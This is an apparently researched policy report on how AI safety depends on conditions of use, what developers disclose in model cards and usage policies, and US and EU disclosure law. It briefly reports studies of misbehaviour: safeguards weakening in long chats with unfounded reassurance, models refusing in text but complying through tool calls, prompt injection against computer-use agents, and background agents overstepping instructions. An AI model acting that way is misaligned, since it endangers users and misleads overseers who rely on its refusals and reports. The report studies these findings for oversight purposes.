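All these savings depend on how much a model's behaviour varies with the conditions of use. If the model behaved the same in short and long conversations, nobody would have to test both.

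OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. This weakness also features in lawsuits. The post gives no failure rate and no conversation length at which the safeguards start to weaken, so a deployer couldn't have used it to set a limit on conversation length.

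OpenAI has since reported improvements. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's figure of over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in tests about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in tests about harm to others. The company doesn't give the rates before or after these changes, so outsiders can't work out how often the model still fails. OpenAI also added short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, which suggests that counting messages in a single chat is too narrow a way to measure length.

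In an independent experiment, reported in *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 50 virtual patients and had an AI model play them in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. An AI judge stopped a conversation if the chatbot crossed a boundary, for instance by promising that nothing could go wrong or by taking on the role of a therapist. When the patients followed a prepared script, 87.3% of conversations ended this way, on average at turn 9.21. When the patients adapted to the chatbot's replies, the share was similar (88%), but the average fell to turn 4.64.

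These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the virtual patients were designed to make the chatbots fail. The scripts also became more demanding as they went on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. But testing only single replies would have missed most of these failures. About half of the failures were unfounded reassurance, the most common type, such as telling a patient they would definitely be fine. A clinic's night assistant could plausibly make the same mistake.

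### Languages

The evidence on languages is more mixed. In the government exercise, Vij and colleagues tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, within about 10 to 15%. On privacy, though, both models did better in some other languages than in English. Each result comes from a single run, and most languages had few annotators.

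Other tests found much larger gaps. In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, refusal of harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to 35–55% in those languages. But *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 prompts and responses in ten languages, and found that the gap had largely closed for the leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.3 percentage points safer in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in languages with more training text, while Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe and Llama 3.1-8B was 17.4 points less safe. The model seems to matter at least as much as the language, so a developer can't rely on another company's results. It also can't assume that results in Bengali apply to Yoruba.

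A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the model didn't understand the question. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four small models identified what the user wanted in 99.2% of English cases, but in only 10.0 to 48.4% of cases across four languages with less training text. Their average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages, which would look like an improvement in a table of safety scores. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, also found that models working in ten African languages often failed to help with unsafe requests because the language of their replies was inadequate, not because they refused.

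This distinction matters to the clinic. If someone asks for help with a crime, a muddled reply gives them nothing useful, and the public may be content with that outcome. But a patient who describes a stroke in Tagalog needs the assistant to understand, so the clinic needs a test of triage in Tagalog and can't rely on refusal tests, even ones that include the language.

### Tools

Access to tools can change a model's behaviour even when the request stays the same. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared identical prompts with and without tools. The violation rate was zero without tools and as high as 85% with them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) put each harmful request in three forms, one as plain chat and two involving a tool. Models refused 44 to 76% of the chat versions but often complied with the tool versions.

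A model can even refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and still found 219 such cases after adding instructions that stressed safety. A grader who read only the text would have recorded these as successful refusals.

An entry such as "tools: yes" would still leave out a good deal. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks that an agent could complete safely and on tasks that it couldn't. Leading models acted unsafely in 5.4 to 7.4% of cases when a safe route existed, and in 26.8 to 40.0% when none did. The gap appeared in all 20 models. For an envelope, which tools a model has may matter less than whether it can stop and hand over to a person when it can't do what the user asked safely.

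### A specimen envelope for the clinic

Suppose the clinic hires a night nurse to approve symptom advice before it goes out, then tests the assistant. Tagalog-speaking staff grade its replies to 300 symptom messages and 300 routine questions, all drawn at random from adult patients' past messages. They also grade 60 simulated conversations of 15 exchanges each. The results in this table are invented, but a real envelope could take the same form.

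| Condition | Status | Evidence | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Tagalog message about an adult's symptoms | Tested | No urgent case told to wait in 300 trials, so a failure rate below about 1% | Nurse approves each reply |
| One routine question in Tagalog | Tested | 4 wrong answers in 300 trials, so a failure rate below about 3% | Assistant replies alone |
| Conversations of 15 exchanges | Known to be weak | Unfounded reassurance in 7 of 60 conversations | Nurse takes over after the first reply |
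| Messages that mix Tagalog and English | Untested | No results from the clinic or developer | Nurse replies |
| Symptoms described in English or Spanish | Untested | Developer's language scores come from exam questions | Nurse replies |
| Messages about children | Untested | The sample included only adults' own symptoms | Nurse replies |
| Tools for booking or prescriptions | Untested | No trials with tools | Clinic doesn't connect them |
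| No nurse on duty | Untested, and outside the usage policy | Staff graded the replies, not what patients did after reading them | No symptom advice; patients get emergency contact details |
| A new model version or effort setting | Untested | All trials used one version and one setting | Clinic repeats the tests first |

The routine answers were wrong more than 1% of the time, and the clinic has decided to accept an occasional error about opening hours. It might not accept even a 1% failure rate for symptom messages answered without the nurse, because with 100 such messages a night, that could mean one dangerous reply every night.

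The clinic's staff had to grade 1,500 replies, which takes 25 hours at a minute each. That is manageable for one use, and most of the table depends on facts only the clinic has, such as who its patients are and when a nurse is present. But the developer may already have evidence that would change several rows, and the clinic would want to know it before building anything. For example, the developer might know that the model struggles when people mix Tagalog and English, or that it reassures people less cautiously after ten exchanges.

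## What do AI developers publish today?

AI developers publish a lot about how they test their models, and each of the largest has a usage policy covering all its models. But they rarely state which uses of a particular model their tests support. To judge whether a model suited its night assistant, the clinic would have to find health scores in one document, rules on symptom advice in a second and recommended uses in a third, then work out how they fit together.

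### Model cards, from two pages to three hundred

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that developers release each model with a "model card", a one- or two-page record of its uses and test results. Commercial face recognition systems were already in use before anyone showed that they made more errors on darker-skinned women.

The card's section on intended use has three fields. Under "primary intended uses", the developer says what the model is for, such as recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest. Under "primary intended users", it says whom it built the model for, such as hobbyists or businesses. The third field, "out-of-scope uses", was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a short piece of text, often a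 word or part of one). In another, the developer refers people with colour photographs to a different model.

These fields were supposed to shape the rest of the card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down results by the groups and conditions that matter for the intended use, so that readers could compare what a model was for with where it had worked. They also thought that people affected by a model (in the clinic's case, the patients) might use its card to seek a remedy.

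The proposal let developers define uses as broadly as they liked. That did little harm when a model had one function, like the smile detector in its worked example. But the developer of a general-purpose model can write "complex tasks" and still complete the field.

"Out of scope" also came to mean misuse. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), a review of the cards that accompany openly released models, found that some entries described what a model does badly, such as giving factual accounts of people or events, while others were closer to instructions. The card for Falcon-180B, a large model from Abu Dhabi, listed "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation", which covers any careless deployment without identifying a particular one. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a template that keeps the three original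 fields but asks for potential misuse under the third. The clinic needs to know what the model does badly, and could easily miss that in a list of prohibitions.

### Four current models compared

The largest developers publish cards that range from a few pages to several hundred. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has nine pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, has more than 300. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, is about 100 pages shorter, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* refers to an even newer card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long web page that the company has kept expanding. Meta's card for Llama 4, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, is older, from April 2025, but states the model's limits more directly than the others.

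| Part of the envelope | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions | Benchmarks, and changes in safety scores since the previous model | Around 200 pages of tests, including health and languages | Tests that include health, users under 18, long conversations and long-running agents | Benchmarks; image understanding with up to five images |
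| Intended uses | Four broad strengths, such as advanced coding | General use, with gains in coding and knowledge work | Five kinds of work, listed in separate documentation | Commercial and research use in 12 languages |
| Permitted uses | Refers to an earlier card, which refers to a policy | Refers to the Usage Policy | The usage policies for all OpenAI services | A licence and a policy; other languages are out of scope |
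| Enforced limits | Product-level safety filters, described in the earlier card | Safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks | Monitoring of tool use; stricter refusals for users flagged as high risk | Trained refusals, which anyone with the model can remove |

Readers have to follow more links for Google than for the other developers in the table. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind says the model is particularly suited to agentic performance, advanced coding, long or multimodal inputs (text mixed with images, sound or video) and algorithmic development. It listed the same four strengths for the previous model. For known limitations, acceptable use and eight other entries, it refers readers to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

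Readers who follow the link learn that Gemini 3 Pro may hallucinate, or make things up, that it is occasionally slow, and when its training data ends. Two pages later, in an entry on risks, Google DeepMind mentions "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" but gives no rate or conversation length. This is the weakness that matters most for a chatbot that reassures patients, and a reader who stopped at "Known Limitations" would miss it.

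A model card can reasonably refer readers to an older card for facts that the new model inherits, such as its architecture. This works less well for limitations, because the new model may have lost some and gained others. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. For known limitations, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, which may not cover what a robot might misjudge.

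### Intended uses that exclude almost nothing

OpenAI says in a footnote to *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, that it intends people to use the model in accordance with its usage policies and terms. By that definition, every use OpenAI hasn't banned is an intended use. For the languages ChatGPT supports, the footnote links to a help page about changing the language setting, which doesn't show how well the model works in any of them.

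Developers describe intended uses more specifically elsewhere, usually in material that promotes their products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a documentation page for software developers, recommends the model for complex reasoning, coding, computer use, research and document creation. The launch post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, adds cybersecurity, science and "professional work", which a clinic could reasonably take to include its own.

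Anthropic comes closer to tying uses to a particular model. Its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, describes Claude Haiku 5.5 as built for high-volume work such as summarisation and browser use. Further down, the page reports a test in which attackers hid instructions in material the model was reading. The chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 0.2% when the model was coding but 24.4% when it was operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic ran the test without the extra protections in its products, and browser use is not quite the same as operating a whole computer. But the model was most vulnerable in a task close to one of its advertised uses. A card organised by use would have put these two facts together, but here customers have to connect them themselves.

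### Rich test results that are hard to apply

The published test results are often detailed and sometimes unflattering. In its August card, OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable replies in simulated long conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such decline in its experiments with real users.

However, a deployer can't treat 90.1% as a forecast. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, ran them without the safeguards in its products, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The clinic can use the scores to compare models, but not to estimate how many dangerous replies to expect in a night.

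OpenAI ran its safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way. It ran its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest setting to find the upper bound of those capabilities. Both choices are sound, and OpenAI states them openly. But a deployer that chooses a high setting for difficult medical questions can't rely on safety scores measured at the lowest one.

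Anthropic found that Fable 5 and its sister model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It fixed most of the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The clinic would connect to the model through Anthropic's programming interface and write its own system prompt, so it wouldn't get this fix automatically. Anthropic publishes its prompts, so the clinic could copy the relevant instructions, but someone there would first have to notice the problem in a document of more than 300 pages.

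Anthropic reports multilingual scores near the end of the card and makes one general statement about languages near the beginning: "Output quality varies by language." The statement doesn't name any language in which the quality is poor.

Tests of long-running agents come closest to describing an envelope. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents based on GPT-6 Astra that keep working for a user in the background. In OpenAI's tests, simulated deadlines ranged from four minutes to a year, and their length made little difference to how often the model tried to get around a warning. But the number of tasks did affect how often a dot overstepped its instructions in a moderately serious way. It did so in 8.6% of runs when it had to complete five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when it had to complete ten. A deployer could turn this result into a rule,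 such as starting a fresh session after every few tasks.

The same appendix also reports that Dots stopped correctly in all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed their permissions partway through a task. This result is weaker than it looks because, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, a true failure rate as high as about 16% is still plausible after 17 trials without a failure.

Cards also change after publication, and both companies keep a log of the changes. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and revised the model's health scores on 22 September because it had set up the tests incorrectly. A clinic that chose the model before the revision would have relied on the wrong scores. Keeping a log is good practice and would suit any published envelope, although it helps only customers who come back to read it.

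### A card that says where the testing stopped

Meta's Llama 4 card is much shorter than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it specifies limits on intended use that theirs mostly leave readers to work out. Meta lists 12 supported languages, including Tagalog, and puts use in any other language out of scope, though developers may adapt the model to more languages if they take responsibility for doing so safely. Meta also says it tested image understanding with up to five images at a time, and that anyone who uses more should do additional testing.

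Llama 4 might still not suit the clinic. "Supported" is a vague word, and a developer can support Tagalog without having tested triage in it. But the clinic would at least know whether its language was supported. Meta's 2024 card for Llama 3.1 listed eight supported languages, and Tagalog wasn't one of them. In the small experiment described earlier, the 8B version of that model gave some unsafe responses in Tagalog and none in English, so anyone who had read the card had some warning.

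Meta probably has more reason to be explicit, because the model card and licence are among the few ways it can influence how the model is used after release. It can't suspend the account of someone who runs the model on their own hardware, or add a filter later.

### How usage policies work

Usage policies contain three kinds of rule. The first is a ban that applies to everyone, such as Anthropic's ban on weapons work. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind summarises its bans by saying that nobody should use the model to build systems that do dangerous or illegal things, compromise security, engage in sexually explicit, violent or hateful activities, or mislead people.

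The second kind allows a use under certain conditions. Examples include Anthropic's requirement that a qualified person review symptom advice and OpenAI's rule on licensed professionals. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy also bars automated decisions that harm people's rights in areas such as healthcare, employment and housing, unless a human supervises them. The three companies' rules agree closely enough that the clinic's unsupervised assistant would conflict with any of them.

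The third kind is an exception to the usual restrictions. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Anthropic relaxes some of its safeguards for organisations it has vetted.

A deployer accepts these rules when it signs up, and several sets may apply at once. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI*, a page of guidance for business customers, makes them responsible for following an acceptable use policy, the Prohibited Use Policy and any terms specific to the service. The page also lists model limitations, separately from the model cards, and encourages customers to set the safety filters to suit their use.

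Each usage policy covers a developer's whole range of models. Anthropic's hub has an "Acceptable Uses" field for each model, but the entries for Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 only refer readers to the Usage Policy. A single policy is easier to learn and enforce, and a ban on malware should hold for every model. But a single policy also permits the same uses for weaker models as for stronger ones. Haiku 5.5's performance drops far more from English to Yoruba than Fable 5.2's does, yet customers may use both models for the same work in Yoruba.

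Usage policies are therefore a fairly good public record of what developers forbid, but a poor guide to what their models can do. Developers write them to prevent misuse and to give themselves grounds for closing accounts. When a model card's entry on acceptable use only links to the policy, a reader may wrongly assume that the developer has checked the uses the policy allows.

### Different terms for governments

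Governments can negotiate terms that differ from the public policy. In 2024 Anthropic wrote on a help page that it might allow selected agencies to do foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but that the bans on weapons and domestic surveillance would stay in place.

In early 2026 a dispute made one of these negotiations public. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human involved.

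Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered, commercially available data into a detailed picture of a person's life. The first reason is about tested conditions, since Anthropic would not permit this use when nobody had shown that the model worked well enough for it. The second reason would apply however well the model worked.

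The department replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. This objection has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But it depends on existing law being adequate, which was one of the points the two sides disagreed about.

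On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It published extracts from the contract and, after criticism, strengthened the wording on surveillance within days.

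The public learned about Anthropic's two exceptions because the negotiations failed. If they had succeeded, outsiders would probably have seen only the general usage policy and a note that some government customers may have different terms. OpenAI disclosed more than that by publishing extracts from its contract, and the quick revision suggests that outside readers can improve a contract when they can see it. But a company that publishes only extracts still chooses which clauses people read.

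### What outside audits measure

The most systematic audit of these documents is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities last published in December 2025. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. The items cover permitted uses and users, how a company enforces its policy, and how often it does so.

The average score on the index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the questions were harder and some companies were new to the index. IBM came first with 95, far ahead of Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31), while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The best-known developers are evidently not the most open, and IBM's score suggests that a company can answer the questions.

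Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the company's o3 and o4-mini models, gives OpenAI a zero on disclosing how it acquired its training data because its answer was too general. OpenAI had answered that it used publicly available information, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. It used nearly the same sentence in its GPT-5.6 card eight months later. If the auditors applied this standard to intended uses, "complex tasks" would presumably also score zero.

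A point on one item can also mean little without a point on another. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a point for explaining how people find out that it trains models on their data, although Google hadn't disclosed which products supplied the data. Similarly, a company could earn points for publishing its permitted uses and its test results even if the tests had little to do with those uses.

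The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a later assessment that covers safety practices more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, praised Anthropic for leading the industry in transparency, citing its published system prompts and specifications of how its models should behave. It credited OpenAI with regular reports on the malicious uses it has disrupted, which give outsiders some evidence of how a policy works in practice. It also told Anthropic to establish stronger safeguards for military use. Five months earlier, Anthropic had lost its government business because it refused to drop two such safeguards.

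## What must be disclosed by law, and to whom?

California requires developers of the largest models to publish each model's supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union requires much more documentation, but most of it goes to deployers and officials. None of these laws requires a developer to list the conditions in which it hasn't tested its model.

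### California's public report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The statute, available as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA's archive of AI laws, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

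A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report has to contain seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images
- its intended uses
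- any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use

This list includes two parts of the deployment envelope, since the restrictions in effect outline the permitted uses. It omits the tested conditions, and the word "supported" is as vague here as in Meta's card for Llama 4.

Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their own safety frameworks. The law requires no other information about testing, and this covers very little of what a deployer needs. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. An assistant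 that tells a stroke patient to wait until morning could kill someone and still fall far short of this definition, so the developer doesn't have to summarise its tests of medical advice.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists testing disclosure among the requirements that lawmakers removed from SB 53, the successor bill.

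Developers can put the required information in a model card or system card. OpenAI's footnote on GPT-5.6's intended uses and languages covers two of the seven items, so the company may well have written it with this law in mind.

### What SB 53 leaves open

The statute doesn't define "intended uses" or "supported", or say how specific a developer must be. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer that wrote "complex tasks" under intended uses would probably comply. The statute also doesn't define "substantially modified", although large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a change requires a new report. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, found that the statute also doesn't define "material modification", the kind of change after which large developers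 must republish a framework.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans don't cover claims about supported languages or intended uses, so a developer that falsely claimed to support Tagalog wouldn't violate them, though it might violate consumer protection law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

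Only the state's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the seven items but face no such penalty if they don't.

A developer may redact its report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore usually see that something has been redacted. But the law doesn't require the developer to include its Tagalog results, so it can leave them out without making a redaction.

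The words "generally applicable" cover the usage policy that every customer accepts, but not terms negotiated with one customer, so a developer can leave a special agreement with a government agency out of the report.

The computing threshold excludes many models altogether. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Llama 3.1-8B, the small model that gave some unsafe responses in Tagalog, has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens:

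$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

That is less than 1% of the threshold. A developer could release a model of this size in California without a transparency report, even though small models often have the largest gaps between languages.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act did not originally require a transparency report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a transparency report with the same seven items as California's, almost word for word.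 It also copies California's redaction rules and its narrow ban on false statements.

The penalties are higher, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services at least every two years. The statement covers who owns the company and whom to contact, but it does not have to cover how people should use the company's models.

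The new office's power to make rules could matter more, because it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore try to require, say, test results for every supported language without passing another law. California's officials have less discretion. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department can't change the definitions itself, and its recommendations concern only who has to publish.

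Both laws face federal opposition. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court could find that federal law overrides one.

### The federal government as a customer

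The federal government can also demand documentation when it buys a model. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies buying large language models, in memorandum M-26-04, to obtain at least the supplier's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way for users to send feedback. An agency therefore learns which uses are permitted, along with any information the card contains about intended uses. Large developers already publish most of this, so the memorandum probably matters more for smaller suppliers.

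A federal contract can also reduce what the public learns. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a contract required a developer to keep a model's intended use secret, the developer might not have to publish that use.

### Three audiences in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers far more developers than the state laws do, and gives different documents to different readers. Under Article 53, in the July 2026 text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must:

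- keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities when they ask
- give a smaller set of information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Only the last of these has to be public, and it shows what went into the model, not what the model is for.

If the clinic with the night assistant were in Rome and had built the assistant itself, it would receive the second set as a downstream provider. If it had bought the assistant from a software company, that company would be entitled to the information, and the clinic would depend on the company to pass any of it on.

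artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what the documents for authorities must contain, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* does the same for the documents given to downstream providers. Both lists start with the tasks the model is intended to perform, the types of AI system it can go into and the applicable usage policies. Annex XI adds evaluation results, but only for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

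Annex XII doesn't mention evaluation results. But it is only a minimum, and Article 53 also requires the information to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The clinic could argue that it doesn't understand the model's limitations if nobody tells it that triage in Tagalog is untested. This seems a fair reading, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the information must be, and it lets developers protect their trade secrets.

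Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

### The "Intended uses" field

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its template, the *Model Documentation Form*, has tick boxes that show who receives each item. Four of the form's fields are relevant to the deployment envelope.

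| Field | What the developer enters | Downstream providers | AI Office and national authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Either the intended uses or the restricted and prohibited ones, in about 200 words | Receive it as a matter of course | On request |
| Types of AI system | Either the types the model can go into or the types it should not, in up to 300 words | Receive it as a matter of course | On request |
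| Acceptable use policy | A link or a copy, or a statement that none exists | Receive it as a matter of course | On request |
| Scope of the training, testing and validation data | A general description of, for example, its subjects, regions and languages, in about 200 words | Do not receive it | On request |

A developer can list only prohibitions in the first field and never state what the model is for, because the wording is "either/or". If it does list intended uses, they can be very broad, since one of the form's examples is "variety of natural language tasks". It may write "N/A" if stating uses or restrictions would be incompatible with the model's licence.

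The form lets developers list forbidden uses instead of intended tasks, but both annexes of the law require the intended tasks. The Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could in principle object to a developer that listed only prohibitions.

The entry on the form must reflect the developer's promotional and sales materials, as well as its instructions, terms, and technical documentation. A developer that advertises its model for sorting patients' messages should therefore include that use if it lists intended uses at all.

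The field on types of system could be more useful to the clinic. A developer that chose the second option could warn against building the model into medical triage systems that no clinician supervises. But if it chose the first option and listed "conversational assistants" and "decision support systems", two of the form's examples, the clinic's assistant would fit both descriptions.

California requires disclosure of supported languages, but the form has no field for them. Languages appear only as an example in the field describing the data, which downstream providers don't receive. An official in Brussels might therefore learn that the testing data contained no Tagalog, but a clinic building an assistant for Tagalog speakers wouldn't find that in its copy of the form.

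The clinic can still ask the developer for more information. Under the Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers commit to giving downstream providers any further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to trade secrets. Developers must normally answer within 14 days. Asking a question such as "Have you tested symptom triage in Tagalog, and what did you find?" is probably the best way for a deployer to learn about an untested condition under any of these laws, but the deployer must already suspect a gap to ask about it.

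The public has no such right. The chapter obliges developers to publish contact details that authorities and downstream providers can use, but only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation itself. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* page has a form for requesting model documentation. On Google's similar page, *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, visitors start by selecting their role.

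### Expected use, in a report for the AI Office

The public is least likely to see the EU documents that come closest to describing a full deployment envelope. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what a developer must include in a "Model Report" for the AI Office. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

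Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. This is more useful than a description of intended uses, because a developer may expect uses it never advertises. For example, it may know that many people ask its chatbot about their symptoms.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. If the justification assumed that the model would have no access to laboratory equipment, the report would have to list such access as one of those conditions. Under Measure 7.3, the developer must also explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into their systems.

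These entries resemble the limits in an aircraft's flight manual, except that they concern large-scale harm. The chapter's named risks include weapons and loss of control over a model. Its list of risk sources also includes using a model for applications that don't match its capabilities, which describes the clinic's problem well. But one clinic's bad advice is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, so a developer could complete the report without mentioning triage.

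The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the developer puts the model on the EU market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The developer must update it if the model's use changes materially. For example, a company might have to revise its report after learning that hospitals had begun to rely on its general chatbot, if the change materially weakened the case for the model's safety.

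Developers publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the protective measures. It doesn't have to include the expected use or the conditions that would undermine the safety case.

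### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, but it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

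The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

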